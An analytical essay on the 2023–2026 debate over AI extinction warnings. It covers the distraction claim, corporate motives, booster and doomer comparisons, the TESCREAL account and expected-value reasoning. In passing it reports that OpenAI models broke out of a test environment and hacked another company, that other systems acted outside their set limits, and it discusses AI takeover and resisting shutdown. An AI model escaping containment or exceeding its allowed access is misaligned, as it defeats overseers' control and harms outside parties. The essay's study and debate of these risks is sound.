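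So far neither version describes the American outcome well. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, which looks as if they successfully avoided regulation. But Amodei has since argued that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and opposition to such a law has come from the administration's side. Regulatory capture doesn't fit either, because there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his September essay.

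### Attention and present harms

The distraction claim is the easiest to test, because researchers can show people warnings and measure how their other worries change. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data.

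Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

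If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, the group that read them should worry less about those harms. The table shows how the extinction headlines affected several ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability that a difference at least that large would arise by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

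| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
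| Immediate harms are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would be serious | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would be serious | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most of the effects on ratings of immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only the one from February is clearly distinguishable from chance. One result favours the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as less serious by 0.42 points, about 5 percent of the scale's range, which fell just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The effect didn't reappear in the larger June experiment, where participants in all groups also rated immediate harms as likelier than existential ones and as something AI was more capable of causing.

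This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers worry less about other things. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of three years of headlines, and almost no evidence about the effect on institutions. Senators have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money to give, whatever the public is worried about. Freire and colleagues make the same distinction in their review, which leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

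Swoboda and colleagues did examine institutions. They set out the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects would distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

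They found the argument mostly unsupported. They write that technology executives are prominent in policy debates because of the power and money they already have, and that executives in other industries have usually played down risks. In 2024 whistleblowers complained that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted people to be afraid. Newsom vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks but signed others on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

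Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter and therefore has a stake in the answer. This is a reason to look for gaps in the paper but not to dismiss it, since readers can check the public record it cites. One gap is that its examples show only that politicians kept dealing with present harms, while the distraction claim is that they did less than they would have otherwise. Testing that claim would require a comparison with a world in which nobody talked about extinction. The paper grants that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning biased data, for instance, might do little about an extinction scenario.

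Government agendas changed in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that opposed talk of AI doomsday, notes that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain's AI safety summit that November. But according to Axios, much of the backlash against AI was still about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres until the researcher's resignation from Anthropic in 2026. More than three years of warnings about extinction had not displaced these concerns. Senator Sanders, whose panel on existential risk Bender and Hanna mocked, has proposed both a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence.

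*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country flooded with false information might respond badly to a pandemic. Someone who accepts this has a reason to reduce present harms even if they care only about preventing extinction.

Gebru gives an example of a real conflict between the two concerns. She told Duran that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human and AI could. Anyone who ranks dangers by that standard will put a small chance of a disaster that kills everyone well above a disaster that kills millions. This conflict concerns the priorities of particular donors and officials, which a survey of ordinary readers can't measure.

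Critics can neglect present harms too. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel argued in 2024 that many progressive scholars who denounce the harms of technology still prefer to study the newest hyped inventions, which hardly anyone uses yet.

### What a motive can change

Even if critics could prove that a company issued a warning only to raise its share price, the warning might still be true. An arms dealer who describes a rival country's missiles has an obvious motive, but a buyer finds out whether the missiles exist by looking for them. Whether a machine that plans better than people would escape their control depends on facts about machines and people, not on Anthropic's stock market flotation.

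A motive does affect how much a listener should learn from the warning alone. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, and then hears a seller warn about it. Because warnings are good for business, the seller would give this one with a probability of 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.5 if it weren't. The listener's odds of 1 to 9 become 1 × 0.6 to 9 × 0.5, or 0.6 to 4.5, which is about 12 percent. If the warning came instead from an independent expert who would give it with a probability of 0.2 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it weren't, the odds would become 0.2 to 0.45, or about 31 percent. A commercial motive can therefore leave a warning with very little value as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. The seller's warning leaves the listener close to the original 10 percent, so the listener has to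 look at the reasons behind it.

Many of the people who warn of extinction don't sell AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he did so to talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. He can't be using extinction to distract people from job losses either, because in January 2026 he also warned that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". Yudkowsky began his warnings long before companies were selling chatbots. The researcher Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic after four months to warn of the danger. Their independence answers the charge of marketing, but they could still be wrong, and people who campaign against a danger have their own reasons to believe in it, such as donations, reputation and twenty years of work.

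Everyone else in the argument also has motives that could be questioned, which doesn't by itself make their claims wrong. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, and so does Gebru. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raises the question of whether Sacks is a hypocrite to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, since he and other White House advisers on AI come from wealthy technology interests.

The evidence on company heads is more mixed. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he worked on the risks of AI as early as 2016, well before Anthropic existed. Gebru, who thinks the warnings are self-serving, says that Musk and other rich investors have talked about this fear for as long as they have been involved in AI, and her memory of 2015 supports that. It is therefore unlikely that they invented the fear to sell chatbots, though they may have found it useful later.

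The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks it is worse if AI companies sincerely believe their warnings. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls the warnings "doom trolling" and compares them to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can't help this while less cautious car makers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop building AI and do everything they can to stop the others. If they don't, he argues, they are causing millions of people anxiety in order to enrich a few shareholders.

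Amodei answers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that if Anthropic stopped, authoritarian powers might get the technology instead, so the company tries to build it carefully and make safety something that companies compete on. Newport's choice leaves out this third possibility, which isn't obviously dishonest but is very convenient, since it permits a company to do what would make it rich anyway. Only actions that cost a company money would be evidence of sincerity, and there have been some. Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These delays are short compared with the years of caution that the warnings would seem to justify.

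Motives matter most in deciding who should be in charge. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but still doesn't want the industry to regulate itself, because a sincere person with a huge commercial interest is a bad judge of when to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Some of the people the critics call doomers agree. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, compared regulation to sport, where the referee can't also play for a team. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), he concludes that "regulation should never come from industry".

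## Boosters and doomers compared, claim by claim

Bender's formula implies that boosters and doomers agree about what AI is, how soon it is coming, how powerful it will be and whether anyone can stop it, and disagree only about whether to look forward to it. This leaves little room for a campaigner against extinction risk who doesn't trust AI companies to write their own rules. On that question, such a campaigner is closer to Bender than to Altman.

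*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) gives the fullest booster's case to compare, along with an answer to the doomers. In September 2026, two people from inside the industry joined Yudkowsky on the doomers' side. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (Salvaggio, 2026), a review of the year, includes Coxon's own explanation of the danger.

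| Claim | A booster | A doomer | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one coherent thing | Andreessen: "the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created" | Coxon, quoted by Salvaggio: "a much smarter thing" | Largely |
| It is imminent | Andreessen: it "will accelerate very quickly from here" | Hubinger, reported by Franzen: extinction possible "within the next decade" | Roughly |
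| It is inevitable | Andreessen: "if we let it" | Yudkowsky and Soares: "If Anyone Builds It" | Yes, but both deny it |
| It will be extremely powerful | Andreessen: "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel" | Coxon, quoted by Salvaggio: it "can kind of take over" | Yes |
| It has something like a mind | Andreessen: "it doesn't have goals" | The 2023 pause letter: "nonhuman minds" | No |
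| What should be done | Andreessen: building it is "a moral obligation" | Yudkowsky: a "ban" | No |

### Shared expectations, people and money

The two camps agree most about AI's power, and some people belong to both. Amodei promises a country of geniuses in a data centre, and by Franzen's account he also warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes OpenAI as wanting AGI to be "an amplifier of humanity" while the company navigates "massive risks".

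They also expect this power fairly soon. Molly White, a critic of the cryptocurrency business, objects that effective altruists and accelerationists, two movements often cast as the doomers and the boosters, both assume that a super-powerful AGI is "just around the corner" (quoted in *Effective obfuscation*). This is true of many of them, but the doomers' warnings depend less on this assumption than the boosters' promises do. If making a dangerous machine safe would take twenty years, somebody who expects the machine in twenty years has good reason to warn people now.

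The complaint that "AI" isn't one thing applies better to boosters than to doomers. In a few pages Andreessen moves from children's tutors to therapists, film-makers and military advisers, as if success in one job implied success in the next. Coxon's "smarter thing" is vague too, but the extinction argument is about one hypothetical kind of system that plans better than people, and the success of image generators doesn't strengthen that argument.

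Boosters and doomers share an error only if the belief they agree on is false. Their expectation that AI will become very powerful is harder to dismiss now than it was in 2023, though curing all diseases and taking over the world are still far beyond proving theorems.

Some people also appear on both sides. In 2023, New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* pointed to Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had both made extravagant promises to investors and were among the most prominent people warning of an AI apocalypse. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru adds that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, whose movement took up extinction risk early. This overlap shows who has influence over AI, but it doesn't disprove the promises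 or the warnings, since a technology can be both useful and dangerous.

### The TESCREAL account

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the overlap to a shared origin. Their 2024 paper, summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the ideals behind the race for AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They argue that eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people trying to build AGI.

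TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to enhance themselves, and perhaps to become something other than human.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which emerged around 1990.
- Singularitarianism: a machine able to improve itself will soon far surpass its makers.
- Cosmism: people or their successors should colonise space and re-engineer it.
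- Rationalism: the community around Yudkowsky, which tries to improve how people reason.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence to do as much good as they can.
- Longtermism: the effects of present actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres, a former longtermist, says that the early eugenicists tried to improve populations by controlling who had children, and that some then imagined producing a species superior to humanity. Genetic engineering, and later the prospect of AI, offered faster ways to do this. Nick Bostrom is the pair's favourite example of the connections between these movements. He is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation.

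In this account, longtermists derive both the promise and the danger of AGI from the same calculation. They reason that most of the people who could ever live will live in the far future, perhaps trillions of them, many as digital minds in computers spread through space. AGI could make that future possible, but a badly built AGI would destroy it and kill everyone alive today. Accelerationists want a similar future but dismiss the danger. Guillaume Verdon, who founded "effective accelerationism" under the name Beff Jezos, puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero".

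Torres calls the disagreement between boosters and doomers a "family dispute" in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres writes, the two movements would be about an inch apart, and three feet from the people who study AI's present harms. Andreessen has called himself a "TESCREAList," according to Ethan Zuckerman in Prospect.

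Scholars still use the account. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adds that the threat of apocalypse hasn't stopped members of the bundle from building AGI but "animates their quest to develop it first". This description fits Amodei and Altman much better than it fits Yudkowsky.

In the main rebuttal, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange, such as that human minds aren't unique and that humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. But a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats share many assumptions too, such as that leaders should be chosen by voting. People also accept one of the seven TESCREAL beliefs without the rest. An effective altruist, for example, may fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres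 and the longtermists is about facts. People who believe AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change, whatever they think about trillions of future people.

Brennan's last point seems right, and it separates the TESCREAL account from the shared-error claim. Gebru and Torres find the common ground in what the two camps hope for, whereas Bender finds it in what they believe about machines. Two people can both want to colonise space and disagree about whether an AI agent would resist being switched off. If the eugenic ancestry is as direct as Gebru and Torres say, it is a reason to scrutinise those hopes, but it doesn't show whether the doomers' fear is justified. Not every doomer belongs to the seven movements, either. Senator Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, doesn't obviously fit any of them.

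### Who thinks AI is inevitable

Bender says that both camps regard AI as inevitable, but Andreessen's "if we let it" and Yudkowsky and Soares's "If Anyone Builds It" are both conditions. Andreessen wrote the essay because he feared that lawmakers would slow the technology down. Elsewhere he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder" (quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*). That accusation makes sense only if people can delay AI. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the technology, which would be pointless if it were bound to arrive.

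The belief that AGI is inevitable is easiest to find among the heads of AI companies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by Altman and Amodei and finds that both present AGI as the next stage of a long human story. AGI seems to arrive "the way water arrives at the sea", although particular firms and investors decided to build it. The belief is convenient for anyone building AGI, because if it is coming anyway, building it adds no danger. Amodei's argument about authoritarian powers is a more careful version, since it depends on what rivals would do.

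On this claim, Yudkowsky and Bender are allies against the laboratories, but they differ enormously about means. Bender urges people to refuse the products, while Yudkowsky supports a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI in breach of it, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and asks how anybody would enforce it without a threat of force, which is a question that deserves an answer. The map in feet and inches puts Yudkowsky's side about three feet from Torres's and only an inch from Andreessen's, yet Yudkowsky and Torres both want a halt, so the map is a poor guide to what people want done.

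In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". Company heads have certainly spread it, but the people who call for a ban are asking governments to close down the part of the industry that supposedly invented their fears.

### The boosters' own charge of anthropomorphism

Boosters and the critics both accuse doomers of seeing minds in machines, in nearly the same words. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. Fortune (2023) reported that he described AI as just a "technical development". He considers it superstition to think AI will "develop a mind of its own", and says it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. Bender and Hanna similarly described the fear as one of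 "machines with minds of their own".

Yet the same essay promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate" and provides "the machine version of infinite love". Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated a copy of the essay, calls this a bait and switch. In his reading, Andreessen treats AI as only a program processing text when somebody mentions a chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife, but credits it with every virtue when describing what it will do for children.

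Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" describes the tutor's words, which may comfort a child whether or not any feeling lies behind them. His claim that medical chatbots are already more empathetic than their human counterparts is also plausible only as a remark about their answers. But the promise of a loving tutor and the warning of a rebellious AI should meet the same standard. Either compassionate and goal-directed behaviour are enough, or both claims require a real mind. Bender and Hanna are more consistent because they reject both claims.

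Andreessen's essay is still a problem for the shared-error claim. He agrees with the critics that AI has no mind and wants nothing, but he concludes that people have a duty to build it as fast as possible, while the critics conclude that people should refuse it. Their disagreement must come from something else, such as how well they think the products work or who they expect to profit.

He also questions the doomers' motives, as the critics do. In the campaign for Prohibition, he writes, sincere Baptists wanted alcohol banned and bootleggers grew rich from the ban. In his view, AI's Baptists are the people who truly fear extinction, and its bootleggers are the chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors. He then lists "AI ethicist" beside "AI safety expert" as a profession whose members "are paid to be doomers". A leading booster thus groups the critics with the doomers, although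 the critics themselves group the doomers with the boosters. In October 2026 the entrepreneur Stephen Messer repeated the charge about motives, writing that everyone selling the story of humanity's death "is selling you something", just before announcing "the most magical age in human history" (Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*).

### What a 5 percent chance is worth

Boosters and doomers also need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a hospital is considering two purchases, each costing $10 million. The first is a diagnostic program that has a 5 percent chance of working and would save $50 million if it did. The expected saving is 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, so the hospital should refuse. The second is a new generator. An engineer warns that the old one has a 5 percent chance of failing in the next great storm, at a cost of $1 billion in deaths and damage. The expected loss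 is 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million, so the hospital should buy the new one.

Each purchase makes sense when the probability is greater than the cost divided by the amount at stake, which is 20 percent for the program and 1 percent for the generator. A salesman who says the program will work is misleading the hospital if he knows the chance is 5 percent, but the engineer said only that the generator might fail, which is true even if it survives the storm.

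The difference comes from the stakes, not from how pleasant each message is. A 5 percent chance of a cure worth $1 billion would also justify spending $10 million, and start-up investors often make such bets. Andreessen's accusation of murder also appeals to the stakes. It gives no reason to think extinction is less likely, but it counts the deaths of patients while a cure is delayed as a harm of caution. The usual reply is that a delayed cure can still arrive, while extinction is permanent.

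A stronger objection is that the probabilities have no sound basis. The hospital can take its 5 percent from the records of similar generators in similar storms. Nobody has records of machines that plan better than people, and no tested theory gives a figure. Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate. If the generator's true chance of failure were 0.5 percent, the hospital would be wrong to replace it, and someone who is only guessing can't tell 0.5 percent from 5 percent.

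Andreessen asks what evidence would falsify the doomers' position and says that they mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!" Gebru recalls hearing more than ten years ago that even a minute chance of a murderous superintelligence outweighs everything else, because so many future people are at stake. With stakes that large, any probability above zero is enough, so the argument could justify almost anything. Brennan replies that the people who reorganise their lives around AI expect it within decades and don't think the danger is one in a billion. Brennan adds that philosophers in these movements do debate such cases, but mostly as paradoxes they would like to escape.

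The objection succeeds against the precise figures, but Verdon's "zero or near zero" has no better basis. When an estimate is doubtful, it is sensible to ask how high the risk must be to justify each precaution. Closing the hospital for every storm season might cost $200 million, which would be justified only if the chance of failure were at least 20 percent, so a rough guess of 5 percent supports buying a new generator but not closing the hospital. Similarly, a poorly founded worry about AI can be enough to justify outside audits but far from enough to justify a permanent ban enforced by military strikes. Bender and Hanna's demand for extraordinary evidence is reasonable for the ban but too strict for the audits.

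### Where the arguments divide

In *Why They Disagree*, first circulated in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to identify where optimists and pessimists disagree. They used transcripts of Lex Fridman's podcast interviews, many of them with scientists and technologists, from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models broke each guest's argument into premises of five types: present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Two models did each step separately, and a third combined their results.

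The study included 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction and 106 pessimistic ones. It compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. It then looked for root disagreements, those that settling another disagreement wouldn't resolve. The last column shows the expected share if people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it.

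| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements about extinction | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4 percent or so. One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. They agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure.

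Boosters and doomers disagree most about causes, including how AI works, so they don't seem to hold one position with different predicted outcomes. Some optimists share part of the critics' view. In six optimistic arguments, AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is a product of human design rather than evolution. The most common pessimistic argument, with fourteen examples, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans.

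The method is poorly suited to testing the shared-error claim because it looks for statements that contradict each other and would miss any mistake that both sides make. The speakers are also guests on a single podcast, and Koçak and colleagues don't try to judge whose premises are true.

Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where about a third of disagreements were about values, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, said that such programs make people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute the measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner is as good as company. The question of whether there is anybody behind the words is close to the centre of their dispute, but not of the one between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

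### Rejecting both camps without the parrot

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the views of both boosters and doomers without relying on any premise about whether AI understands. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) objects that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species", highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Like the "stochastic parrots" critique, it argues that the two camps share an error, but here the error is about how independent the machines will be. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

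The argument in *AI as Normal Technology* draws on studies of how inventions spread. In lecture slides with the same title, Narayanan separates several stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model, and companies build products on it, such as an editor that helps write code. Some people then start using the products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves, and habits and organisations adapt only later. He describes a "big gap between models and products", and tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. According to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the prediction is that even transformative effects will unfold slowly. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners had rebuilt the works around them, which took decades.

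This account fits two findings that the parrot argument can't easily explain together. METR's measurements show capability doubling every few months, while Furman sees productivity gains that are "debatable and not large". Both can be right if firms have to reorganise before the gains appear. If the models lack understanding, that might explain the small gains, but not the rapid improvement.

"Normal technology" has weaknesses. AI that writes software and runs office procedures might do much of the adapting itself, which would speed up adoption. Its answer to the doomers is also less complete than its answer to the boosters. The general prosperity that boosters promise depends on millions of firms using the technology, but a system could in principle escape from the laboratory that built it before any firm had bought it. To rule that out, Narayanan and Kapoor need their further claim that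 people can keep control of such systems, which Yudkowsky denies.

The parrot argument adds to their account an explanation of why so many people treat AI as a separate species, which is that fluent language makes readers imagine a speaker. It also gives a reason to keep chatbots out of some jobs, however quickly AI is adopted. A caller to an eating disorder helpline may need someone who understands the call, and will need that just as much when the technology is forty years old. The argument offers much less on how powerful AI will become, and how soon.

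### A sympathetic critic's view of 2026

Salvaggio, who read the parrots paper line by line in October, published a review of the year on 6 December 2026 under the subtitle "The year of rogue AI that wasn't". Salvaggio still defends the paper and thinks most people who dismiss it have read it in bad faith. But the review's case against the doomers is more about money and power than about the nature of language models. Salvaggio repeats the charge that tales of doom raise the value of companies about to sell shares, and quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who compares the warnings of Hinton and Coxon to a big fireworks display that makes the owners' show of power more exciting.

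Salvaggio is particularly hard on Coxon, describing him as someone whose evidence is a belief that science fiction must be true. Coxon had argued that everyone who writes science fiction about AI comes to see a big risk of a takeover, and that the trope contains "an obvious grain of truth". That is a poor argument, because novelists need conflict and a well-behaved machine doesn't supply it. But Salvaggio is wrong to say that Coxon's only job was with OpenAI, since he resigned from Anthropic.

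Whether there was rogue AI in 2026 depends on what "rogue" means. No machine rebelled against humanity, but several systems acted outside the limits people had set for them. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company.

The review also quotes a follow-up by Bender, who describes the output of these systems as papier-mâché of the training data "molded around the balloons" of the training steps, the company's hidden instructions and the user's words. This description fits current products better than the 2021 paper's account because it includes influences other than the likelihood of word sequences, though the material is still other people's text.

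Salvaggio's most serious example comes from the war in Iran, where an American strike on a school killed more than 120 children. The military had used Maven, Palantir's automated targeting system, and the press soon asked whether to blame Claude. Kevin Baker, whose essay on Maven the review recommends, objected that the words "AI error" had "domesticated the event" into something that better software could have prevented. That account leaves out the people who chose the targets and approved the strikes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, had made a related complaint in September, that the choice "between AI apocalypse and AI redemption" draws attention away from data centres and AI war machines. Baker's objection applies to anyone who treats the program as the one who acted, whether or not they worry about extinction.
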